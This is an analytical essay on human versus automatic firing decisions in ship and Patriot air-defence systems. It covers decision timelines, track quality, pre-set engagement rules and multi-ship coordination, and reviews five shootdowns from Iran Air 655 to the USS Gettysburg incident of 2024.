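Suppose a ship's radar detects an object 24 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres a second, so that it will arrive in 80 seconds. If the software takes 20 seconds to track and classify it, and an interceptor missile takes 30 seconds to reach it, an officer has 30 seconds to decide. With two such objects, an officer who considers them one after the other has 15 seconds for each.

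The officer has even less time to decide if the ship must be able to fire a second interceptor when the first misses. Suppose the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor has hit, and a second needs 15 seconds to reach the object, which is now closer. That leaves the officer 10 seconds to decide, or 5 seconds per object if there are two.

Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, describe the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which they helped to develop at the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. The curvature of the Earth can hide a missile flying just above the sea until it is about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) away. A supersonic missile may cover that distance in 20 seconds. A manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds to track the missile, launch an interceptor and hit the target. They conclude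 that a person cannot make the decision in such a case.

Much of this work became automatic long before supersonic missiles were common. Just after the Second World War, crews still coordinated sensors and weapons by hand. Young (1992) explains in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* that this stopped being possible with radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons, because only computers could do the constant calculations that kept radar and missile working together. Choosing whether to send probabilities to an operator or directly to an external control unit therefore concerns one decision in a chain that is mostly automatic either way.

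The time a person takes also affects how many shots the ship can fire. The US Navy rates a ship's defence by the chance of stopping every missile in an attack. If there are N missiles and the ship stops each one with probability P_def, the chance of stopping them all is P_def to the power N. If the ship can engage each missile M times, and each attempt succeeds with probability P_e, then

P_def = 1 − (1 − P_e)^M

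Suppose four missiles attack a ship, and each of the ship's attempts to stop a missile succeeds 83% of the time. With three attempts per missile, the ship stops each missile with a probability of 99.5%, and the chance that at least one of the four gets through is 2%. If waiting for a person leaves time for only two attempts per missile, the probability of stopping each missile drops to 97%, and the chance that at least one gets through rises to 11%.

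This calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, which is doubtful if the same trick defeats all of them. Mixing missiles, guns and decoys makes the assumption more reasonable. The formula also covers only real attacks, so a ship that fired at every airliner within range could get the same score. It therefore measures how much a person's decision time lowers the chance of stopping an attack, but not how much that time helps prevent mistaken firing.

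### From track to shot

Roe, in *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations*, describes software for US ships with the NATO Seasparrow missile, a short-range defence against anti-ship missiles. The first version was due in 1991. An engagement typically takes 20 to 70 seconds from detection, and the software can run it without an operator's intervention. In outline, the steps are:

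1. **Track.** The software collects reports from radars, infrared sensors and receivers that pick up radar emissions. It compares positions, speeds and identities to work out which reports belong to the same object.
2. **Identification.** The software selects all missiles, and all incoming aircraft that are hostile or unknown, for the next step.
3. **Threat ranking.** It gives each object a threat value based on the time left to engage it, taking into account its range, speed, heading and ability to turn.
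4. **Pairing with a weapon.** It chooses a weapon and the number of missiles to fire. This depends on which weapons are free, how much ammunition they have and whether they would interfere with each other.
5. **Check against pre-set rules.** The rules can differ by direction around the ship. They affect the choice of weapon and determine whether the order goes out automatically.
6. **Firing.** The software sends the target's position to the weapon system, which finds the target with its own radar and launches.
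7. **Assessment.** The software uses other sensors, and the judgment of the person at the missile radar's console, to establish whether the target is still flying. A surviving target goes back into the ranking.

The ranking depends mainly on time, not on the probability that an object is hostile. An unidentified aircraft 20 seconds away may therefore rank above a known enemy aircraft a minute away. This is sensible for deciding which object to deal with first, but it makes the identification in step 2 more important, because an object that passes that step by mistake can rank first.

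The software can correct some mistakes. If the target's identity changes to "friend", the software cancels the order to the weapon. If the sensors lose the target, the software estimates its position from the last known course and speed until it can end the engagement, but the estimate will be wrong if the target turns.

### Track quality and pre-set rules

The Ship Self-Defense System gives each track a number for how likely it is to correspond to a real object. Waves, rain, coastlines and enemy jamming can all produce false tracks, and an automatic system might fire at one. Prengaman and colleagues regard preventing such mistakes as perhaps the most important requirement of the design.

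Engineers estimate how often each sensor produces a false track. A track's quality is the base-10 logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that kind. For example, if a radar produces one false track in 24 hours, its new tracks start at 1.38. Each further detection raises a track's quality, and each missed detection lowers it. An increase of 1 means false tracks of that quality are ten times rarer. In areas with many false echoes, the system may wait for more evidence before it accepts a track.

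The system compares the quality with a threshold for each possible action. It also checks pre-set rules, which the ship's operators assign to sectors around the ship. Prengaman and colleagues give an example of such rules, simplified here.

| Condition | Missile | Gun | Decoys and deceptive jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of the track | Radar | Radar | Any sensor |
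| Invalid replies to the military "friend or foe" query | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots | None entered |
| Response setting | Normal | Sensitive | Normal |
| Automation | Automatic | Automatic | Semi-automatic |

An officer who selects "Sensitive" gets a faster response but accepts a lower track quality, and so more false actions. The software translates the word into a threshold that the designers fixed beforehand. This makes the setting quick to use, but the officer cannot tell from the word alone how many more false actions to expect.

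Track quality is different from the posterior probability that an object is hostile. More radar detections make it more certain that something is there, but radar also detects airliners very well, and an airliner may have a higher track quality than a missile skimming the waves. The identification and the other rules must therefore protect against shooting down an airliner.

The example rules would offer limited protection. An airliner with a strong tailwind can exceed 500 knots over the ground, and it has no military transponder to answer the query. Operators can also enter limits on altitude and on how close the object will pass, which a ship near an air route would need, but the example leaves these blank.

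In the accounts by Roe and by Prengaman and colleagues, identity, speed, position and track quality are separate conditions. Neither account describes a weapon that fires when a single probability of hostility crosses an action threshold. Officers can read and discuss separate conditions more easily than a formula. But as with the identification rules that Ralston examined, nobody may have calculated how strong the evidence is when an object only just meets every condition.

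### Operating modes

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines 28 air defence systems and describes two general modes. In manual mode, the operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system can detect objects and fire at them within limits set by people, while the operator supervises. For example, the shipboard Phalanx gun can destroy incoming rockets in this mode.

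Armed forces can use similar technology in different ways, as two larger American systems show. Aegis is a naval combat system with a radar that can search, track and guide missiles at the same time. Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US naval officer, compares the two. The table compares them with the ship systems described by Roe and by Prengaman and colleagues.

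| System | Published modes | What a person does during an engagement |
|---|---|---|
| NATO Seasparrow | Manual, semi-automatic and automatic | Monitors the display, and can assign a weapon, order an engagement, hold fire or break off |
| Ship Self-Defense System | Semi-automatic or automatic, set for each weapon | Responds to recommendations in semi-automatic mode and supervises in automatic mode |
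| Aegis | Able to fire without approval, but normally set to require it | Monitors the assessment and permits or refuses the launch |
| Patriot | Automatic under supervision, or with a person deciding on each launch | Monitors and can intervene, or makes the decision to fire |

On the external route, people start their work well before the engagement. Before a deployment, an Aegis crew collects information about likely threats and writes if-then rules, which can refer to an object's position, course, speed, identity and reply to the electronic query. Operators should update the rules when the ship moves to another region. An automatic launch may therefore follow rules that someone wrote weeks earlier in a different region.

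The US Navy deliberately interrupts the Aegis sequence before firing. The rules call for a person's permission, and a key-operated switch can disable the launchers. The switch does not depend on the rules being written correctly, but somebody has to turn the key in time. Montgomery opens her paper with an invented attack in which a ship with its switch off has less than five seconds of warning and is hit.

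Operators told Montgomery that they did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire without permission. They found it hard to understand how its rules interacted, and they knew that air turbulence and coastlines could make the radar show false objects or miss real ones. Both problems can be tested, which makes them better reasons for caution than a general dislike of automation. For example, a navy could run the rules on recorded air traffic to see which objects they would have selected.

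US Army crews ran Patriot in automatic mode under supervision in Iraq in 2003, until a third friendly-fire incident led to an order against the fully automatic modes. Montgomery attributes the difference from naval practice partly to the task. The Army expected a known and narrow threat to a fixed area, whereas a ship in peacetime may meet many kinds of aircraft and missiles, and one mistaken launch could start a conflict. The Navy also has a strong tradition that the captain takes responsibility for every use of lethal force.

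The name of a mode is a poor guide to how much a person can contribute. Bode and Watts point out that when a system works at machine speed, a requirement for approval can in practice become a veto with a time limit. Supervising is also hard work. Roe reports that some operators of the ship systems were already "severely overloaded" and needed better consoles.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over air defence has become meaningless in some situations, and they want international law to limit such weapons. Montgomery also thinks that operators have too little time, but she argues for building justified trust in the machine, since a rushed person may make worse decisions. They disagree about whether a state should give up a weapon that people cannot properly supervise, or use it because it reacts faster than they can.

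### One unit directing another

In these systems, the unit that detects an object is often not the one that fires. A rotating search radar covers a wide area but may take several seconds per turn. If its track is not yet good enough for a weapon, the Ship Self-Defense System directs a gun or missile system's more precise radar at the same object. The new measurements arrive quickly and can raise the track quality above the threshold for firing.

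Roe describes a similar arrangement between two missile systems. The search radar could not measure height, so the software could use the Seasparrow's tracking radar to get more precise data for aiming the Rolling Airframe Missile launcher and firing the missile. The software sent the target's position to the Seasparrow system with an order to hold fire, so that system worked only as a sensor, although it had missiles ready to launch.

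Several ships need a way to decide which of them will fire. Without one, two ships may shoot at the same missile while another missile gets through untouched. Moskowitz, Gassler and Paulhamus (2002), in *A Comparison of Tactical Ballistic Missile Defense Engagement Coordination Schemes*, simulated four solutions:

- **Free fire:** Each ship chooses its own targets without regard to the others.
- **Sectors:** Planners assign each defended site to one ship, which engages only missiles heading for its own sites.
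- **First launch:** Each ship plans alone, but announces its launch so that the others leave that missile to it.
- **Distributed decision:** The ships share their possible shots before launching. Each ship runs the same selection program on the same data, so all of them should arrive at the same assignment.

In the simulation, four ships faced 20 ballistic missiles that arrived within ten seconds. Each ship could usually handle five at once. The fleet had just enough capacity, so engaging a missile a second time unnecessarily almost always left another unopposed. No missile was within reach of all four ships, and four missiles were within reach of only one ship. The researchers ran each scheme 100 times under ideal conditions and 100 times with realistic errors in detection, tracking and communication.

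| Scheme | Missiles nobody engaged, ideal conditions | Missiles nobody engaged, realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Free fire | Almost always 4 or 5 | Similar, but sometimes 3 |
| Sectors | 5 or 6 | Usually 5 or 6, sometimes 4 |
| First launch | Fewer than with free fire or sectors | Not much worse than in ideal conditions |
| Distributed decision | Almost none | Clearly worse than in ideal conditions, but still the best result |

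The sector scheme did badly because the attack did not match the plan. One ship had to defend sites targeted by nine missiles, while another had no threatened sites to defend and took no part. Under this scheme, no ship wasted a shot on a missile that another ship was engaging, but the idle ship could not help.

Under first launch, the ship farthest from the interception point has to launch earliest because its interceptor has the longest flight. It may engage an incoming missile that a closer ship could have handled, then lack capacity for one that only it can reach. The distributed decision avoids much of this problem by comparing the possible shots beforehand. The program rules out ships that are too busy or short of interceptors and is designed to spread the work among the rest.

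Under realistic conditions, the main problem was that the ships' shared picture of the attack was inaccurate. It contained an average of 1.3 track numbers for each object. If one missile has two numbers, two ships can each follow the scheme correctly and still fire at the same missile. Such duplicates caused 96% of the unnecessary engagements with first launch and 88% with the distributed decision, while late messages mattered much less.

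Only one of the 400 realistic runs ended without any missile getting through, and it used the distributed decision. These results were also affected by interceptors that failed or missed, which the ideal conditions excluded.

Coordination also takes time. The distributed decision allowed at least 4.4 seconds for all ships to reach the same assignment under ideal conditions and 12.25 seconds under realistic ones. In the 80-second example at the start, 12 seconds of coordination would reduce the officer's 30 seconds to 18.

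The researchers tested one attack with one type of ship, so the ranking could differ under other conditions. For instance, sectors would work better if the missiles were spread evenly over the defended sites. But duplicate tracks would cause problems in any scheme that relies on shared track numbers, no matter how well it chooses which ship fires.

### Sensors, decoys and missiles

The harm from a mistaken command depends on whether it points a radar or launches a missile, so the designers of the Ship Self-Defense System set a tolerated rate of false actions for each kind of action. These rates are classified.

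| Action | Tolerated rate of false actions |
|---|---|
| Alerting operators, or automatically pointing a tracking radar | One in 24 hours |
| Recommending an engagement, launching decoys, or firing in a quick-reaction setting | One in x hours |
| Normal automatic firing of the close-range gun | One in 10x hours |
| Normal automatic launch of a missile | One in 100x hours |

The designers could tolerate mistaken recommendations 100 times as often as mistaken missile launches, because the operator has a chance to reject a recommendation. The quick-reaction setting gives up much of this protection for speed, which is hard to justify unless the crew already expects an attack.

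If x were 100 hours, a ship running continuously in automatic mode would mistakenly launch decoys about every four days, fire its gun about every six weeks, and launch a missile about every 14 months. The Navy planned the first version for a class of 12 ships. If all 12 ran continuously in automatic mode, one of them would mistakenly launch a missile about every five weeks. The real value of x may be far higher, and ships do not spend all their time in automatic mode.

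Engineers can count false actions without firing anything by running the system and recording what it would have done. This makes false actions much easier to measure than human judgment in combat. But to be 95% confident that a system makes no more than one false launch in 10,000 hours, they would need about 30,000 hours without a false launch, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running. The result would also apply only to conditions like those in the test.

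The example rules in the earlier table allow missiles and guns to fire automatically but set decoys and deceptive jamming to semi-automatic, even though these are less harmful. Prengaman and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that the rule for decoys accepts tracks from any sensor and has no minimum speed, so it would apply to many more objects. Even though an operator can switch a jammer off, turning it on may still need a person's approval if the software would otherwise do so all day.

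### Wrong identifications and unforeseen conditions

When an assessment goes directly to an external control unit, a wrong identification can lead to a launch before anyone has time to question it. The Seasparrow software's automatic cancellation helps only if the correct identity arrives soon enough. If the interceptor flies for 30 seconds, a correction after 10 seconds may still save the aircraft, provided that the crew or the software can stop the missile in flight. People also act on wrong identifications, as accidents with Patriot and the Aegis cruiser Vincennes show, but a person can at least ask for another check.

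Pre-set rules can fail even when the software applies them perfectly. Suppose one rule allows fire at unidentified objects moving faster than 500 knots, and another forbids fire at aircraft inside a civilian air corridor. If an unidentified airliner flying faster than 500 knots leaves the corridor to avoid a thunderstorm, the rules allow the system to fire at it. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and a crew might not notice the problem until an aircraft was in that situation.

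A rule may also exclude a real threat. Bode and Watts cite media reports that the Russian Pantsir-S1 system struggled to stop small, often slow drones in Libya, and that some of the systems were destroyed. The reports do not establish that a speed limit was the cause. But a minimum of 500 knots, as in the Ship Self-Defense System example, would keep the missile and the gun from automatically engaging any such drone. Lowering the minimum would make drones eligible for automatic engagement, along with light aircraft, helicopters and perhaps birds.

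During sea trials of the Ship Self-Defense System, the weather created a layer of air that trapped radar waves close to the surface, so echoes from several hundred miles away appeared to come from nearby. The system still found the two target drones because its designers had prepared for false echoes of this sort. It did so largely by measuring speed from the change in frequency of the returning waves.

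In a simulation by Moskowitz and colleagues, a planning program set up the ships' radar searches to detect 95% of the missiles early enough. The program wrongly assumed that the missiles would reflect more radar energy than they did. As a result, the ships detected only 84% in time, and in 708 of 4,500 planned cases they never detected the missile. All the ships used the same planning method, so they shared its error.

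### Errors across a network

If one ship wrongly labels an airliner "hostile" and sends the label to other ships, they may have no evidence to challenge it. Bodenmüller noted that common data links transmit only the final identification. The danger is greater when the receiving ship's weapons respond automatically, because they can act on the mistake as soon as the message arrives.

Under free fire, every ship in range might launch at the airliner, while under the distributed decision normally only one would. All the ships would still agree on that launch because they ran the same program on the same data, so their agreement would not confirm that the label was correct.

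Networks can also merge separate objects into one track. If two missiles fly close together under one track number, a ship may announce that it is engaging the first, and the other ships may engage neither. Two ships can also agree that there are two missiles but number them the opposite way round. The distributed scheme reduces this risk by treating missiles within a kilometre of each other as a group and assigning the group to one ship where possible. That ship can then engage both missiles without having to agree with other ships on which is which.

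Sectors still work if the ships lose their link, because the ships do not need to communicate once they have their assignments. First launch becomes free fire if no announcements get through, although in a small attack the ships might be able to observe each other's launches. The distributed decision depends most on the network because it requires exchanging the most data. A fleet could keep sectors as a reserve plan, despite their poor results in the simulation.

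The link may also carry the order to hold fire. If the operator of a distant launcher loses contact with it, the launcher has to follow an instruction it was given earlier. It can stop, which leaves the defended site without that weapon, or continue under its last rules, with nobody able to correct a wrong identification. An opponent who can jam the link and knows the instruction can exploit either choice, by attacking after the launcher has stopped or by causing it to fire at the wrong aircraft.

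## Air-defence accidents on both routes

Air defences have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft both when a person chose to fire and when a system fired automatically. Five cases between 1988 and 2024 left enough evidence to trace, at least roughly, what the system calculated, what people knew and where the mistake began.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The aircraft was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed it.

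Aegis measured the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude, and recorded the replies from its transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. It did not calculate a probability that the aircraft was hostile, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it could not identify the type of aircraft. Investigators could use the ship's tapes to compare the Aegis data with what the crew had reported.

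| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Only a Mode III code, which civil aircraft use | Also a military Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, with several people recalling 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Increasing, with one report of 445 knots |
| Position | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide | Off the usual centreline and apparently moving to attack |

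The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had set his query equipment to the area around Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and the setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day may have let the ship receive a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator read the code once and announced a possible F-14, and another crew member added that label to the large screen.

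The reported descent is harder to explain, because the console of the man who kept announcing it showed the altitude rising steadily. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread information that contradicts it. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed on the reports without checking the altitude on his own console. The captain was watching a large screen that could not show altitude.

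Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number used by the frigate USS Sides. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds, while the friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. A colleague reported a similar speed for the airliner, 445 knots, but this may be a coincidence.

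Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had less than a minute for the final decision. He was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had thrown books and loose equipment onto the floor of the control room. When an officer said that the aircraft might be an airliner, the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited until it was much closer before turning the firing key.

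The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought that altitude would probably not have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Suppose that a descent towards the ship is ten times as probable for an attacker as for an airliner, and that a climb is five times as probable for an airliner as for an attacker. By Bayes' rule, if the probability of hostility starts at 50%, the false report of a descent raises it to 91%, whereas the true climb would have lowered it to 17%. Crowe in effect thought that both ratios were much closer to 1.

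Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. An automatic system might still have fired on the airliner, because local guidance required American forces to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A pre-set rule that allowed fire at any approaching "assumed enemy" that ignored warnings would have selected Flight 655, even with perfectly accurate sensor data. Crist ordered the guidance corrected.

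The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Some of them identified it as an Iranian civil flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat to his ship after considering its path, its lack of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done. But the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, and the ship's crew was not in a gun battle. People could therefore interpret the data correctly, but the captain of the Vincennes may not have had the same chance to do so.

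The crew's errors also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first told the press that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. The inquiry contradicted all three claims. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to rely almost entirely on the matching but mistaken memories of several crew members.

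The reviewers found no culpable conduct on the Vincennes. Crowe recommended a display that separated vital information from the rest and asked the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American ground-based Patriot system shot down two allied aircraft. Hawley (2017) describes both cases in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the accidents.

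In the first case, the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The rules allowed a Patriot unit to fire at such a missile in self-defence. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide and launched after the aircraft failed to answer an electronic query, killing both airmen. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

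The operating mode in this case is less clear. Hawley writes that Patriot units could "remain" in automatic mode after the accident, which suggests they were already using it, but the British account describes a launch by the crew. In either mode, people had a chance to question the classification. Hawley says they acted as they had been trained to, in an army that encouraged them to trust the system.

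Commanders then told units to keep their launchers on standby so that the software could stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people time to check again. This safeguard failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the units to bring their launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the first available launcher fired automatically.

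The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died. The director had given the order that led to the launch but did not intend to fire, and either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) distinguishes between sharing and trading control, which helps explain this mistake. People and computers share control when they handle different parts of a task at the same time, and trade control when one takes over from the other. Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode trades control to the computer. With the launchers on standby, the director could easily think he still had control, because nothing would fire until he gave an order.

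An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the missile in flight and had not done so. Hawley considers this hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an aircraft. The reprimand would also not have fixed the false track or the double meaning of "ready".

### Monitoring a reliable system

Hawley traces the accidents to a design decision that engineers had made decades earlier. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space, where few objects could be mistaken for a target, and people would have accepted great risks to stop a nuclear attack. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and false tracks.

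When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using its automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot units used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. It then gave crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them, although supervising an automatic system requires a good understanding of how it can fail.

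His explanation is that people who watch a system that usually works have little to do, so their attention drops. They also lose track of the wider situation, such as which friendly aircraft are nearby, because they no longer need it for routine work. Their skills fade for lack of practice. When the system makes a mistake, they have to notice it, work out what is happening and take over a task they seldom perform.

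An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better displays may help in that minute, but they cannot replace the experience the crew did not get during the rest of the day. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

He proposes three remedies:

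- **Limited trust:** Crews should learn from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs closer checking.
- **Real expertise:** Training should include difficult and unfamiliar cases. Before 2003 it concentrated on fixed drills, so the crews could be as helpless as the software in a situation that nobody had foreseen.
- **Earlier testing with users:** Developers should try out prototypes with skilled operators while there is still time to change the design. The usual military process leaves most testing until the system is nearly complete.

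The Army adopted parts of this. By 2017 it had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, increased oversight of decisions to fire, and included cases like those of 2003 in its training. Crews also learned to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

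The Air Force had imposed a stricter limit after the second accident, barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its own controllers. This protects friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile may arrive before the controllers give permission. No more missiles came during that phase of the war, so nobody found out what harm the delay might have caused.

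Hawley's account of how the accidents happened is persuasive, and the experiments with imperfect aids support it. His evidence that loss of skill caused them is weaker, because he has no comparison with well-trained crews facing the same false tracks. He reports that an Army investigator thought Hawley's 1992 working paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The published version came out in 2005 and discusses the 2003 war, so readers cannot tell from it how specific the original warning was.

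### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air-defence crews were expecting retaliation.

Iran's civil accident investigators said in their 2021 final report that the crew had moved the launcher, a mobile Tor system with its own radar, and had failed to realign it with north. The directions on the display were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the required permission.

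A Revolutionary Guard commander said soon after the accident that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. None of these accounts mentions a calculated probability of hostility. The radar detected a real object, but its misalignment made an ordinary departure look like an attack, and better tracking would not have corrected the false course.

A Canadian government team working from outside Iran found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It blamed Iran's authorities for leaving the airspace open to civil flights, and criticised them for providing too little evidence for their account of the misaligned launcher. That account is therefore less certain than the account of the Vincennes, which investigators could check against recordings.

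If Iran's account is right, the approval procedure failed because one person could bypass it. A launcher that needed a code from the coordination centre to fire would have prevented this launch, although an attacker could then disable the launcher by jamming the link. Closing the airspace for a few hours would have protected the airliner without weakening the defence.

### The Gettysburg and its own aircraft

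On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), based on the Navy's investigation, adds that the ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

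The ship had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The error was plausible. The carrier group had already shot down two such missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

Several systems that should have corrected the mistake were not working properly. The Link 16 radio network had been down for about three hours that evening and had worked poorly for weeks. The ship's electronic "friend or foe" equipment also had repeated faults. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on duty did not know it was not working. A helicopter landing had required the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the launches, and an airborne radar aircraft also had problems.

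In Ralston's example, a missing reply raised the probability of hostility from 10% to 20%. But if the ship's equipment is broken and displays no replies from any aircraft, the missing reply is not evidence of hostility, and the probability should stay at 10%. The software or the operator can make this correction only if the fault is known.

The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". With friendly jets ruled out, a missile was the obvious explanation during an attack. The carrier's flight schedule or a radio call could have alerted the crew that the jets might be friendly, but some communications that night went unacknowledged.

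The published accounts do not include how long the captain had to decide, but they show how little time there was to correct the mistake. The second launch came about a minute after the first, and the chance to stop the second missile had probably passed before most people understood what the first had hit. An officer responsible for monitoring the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, although someone had already said "Stop shooting at us" on the radio.

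The investigation held the captain responsible. According to TWZ, it concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

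The Navy removed the captain from his post in January 2025. Its officials told reporters that the identification problem affected other ships, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. It also started 15 training initiatives. The repairs address the missing data, and the training may help crews notice when data are missing. A prominent warning that "friend or foe" equipment is unreliable would help on either route, since an automatic system could also use it to suspend firing.

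### How the operator's role narrowed

Bode and Watts argue that accidents like these resulted from armed forces adding automatic functions to air defence one at a time over a long period. In their account, each addition moved the operator from controlling the system towards supervising it, though no single one seemed to abolish human control. By the end, the operator often had the small but very difficult task of judging within seconds whether a complex system had made a mistake.

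In their view, the operator needs to understand how the system works and the situation around it, and have enough time to question a proposed target. They also argue that repeated use without these conditions leads armed forces to treat this weaker control as normal and acceptable for new weapons.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's history fits the first part of this argument. Early gun crews decided for themselves whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. By the 1970s, computers could recommend which air-defence unit should engage which target. Patriot then placed some of that decision-making in the weapon system, and in both Gulf wars units ran it in automatic mode against ballistic missiles while operators monitored it.

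Some cases support the argument better than others. The 2003 F/A-18 accident fits it well because the director did not understand what his order would do in that mode. The Vincennes fits less well. Its captain had little time, but the crew had accurate data on their consoles and made the identification themselves, so more control over the radar would hardly have helped. On the Gettysburg, the main problem was missing information, which would also have affected a crew using older equipment.

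There is also a strong case for the development that Bode and Watts criticise. Despite his warnings, Hawley accepts that defending against many ballistic missiles at once requires highly automatic systems. People who check every step too closely can cause the defence to fail. If ten missiles arrive over one minute and an officer needs 15 seconds to decide on each, there is time for only four decisions, and the other six missiles get through unopposed.

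It is harder to establish how well automatic defence worked in such attacks. Hawley and his co-authors describe Patriot's engagements of ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars as successful, but scientists have disputed its performance in 1991. A person may be unable to act fast enough, but that is not evidence that a particular machine can do the job.

### Which route is safer

The table compares the five cases.

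| Case | What the system computed or showed | Who or what decided | Time | Where the error entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Accurate course, speed and climb; a military code that probably came from another aircraft | The captain | 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first warning, under a minute at the end | False identification and false reports of a descent |
| Tornado, 2003 | Classification as an anti-radiation missile | The crew launched, according to the British inquiry; mode unclear | About a minute | Misclassification, which the crew trusted |
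| F/A-18, 2003 | False track of a ballistic missile | The system, after an officer made the launchers ready | Not given by Hawley | Radar interference, then an order with an unintended effect |
| Flight 752, 2020 | A real aircraft on a false course, according to Iran | The operator, without permission | Ten seconds, according to an Iranian commander | Misaligned launcher and lost communications |
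| Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly jets taken for cruise missiles | The captain | Decision time not published; about a minute between launches | Faulty identification equipment and a belief that all jets had landed |

A person clearly decided to fire in three cases, and the system clearly fired automatically in one. Comparing the accident rates of the two routes also requires knowing how many comparable encounters each route handled, and nobody has published those numbers. If the operator route handled 90% of the encounters and the external route 10%, the external route had three times the accident rate. If each handled half, the operator route had three times the rate.

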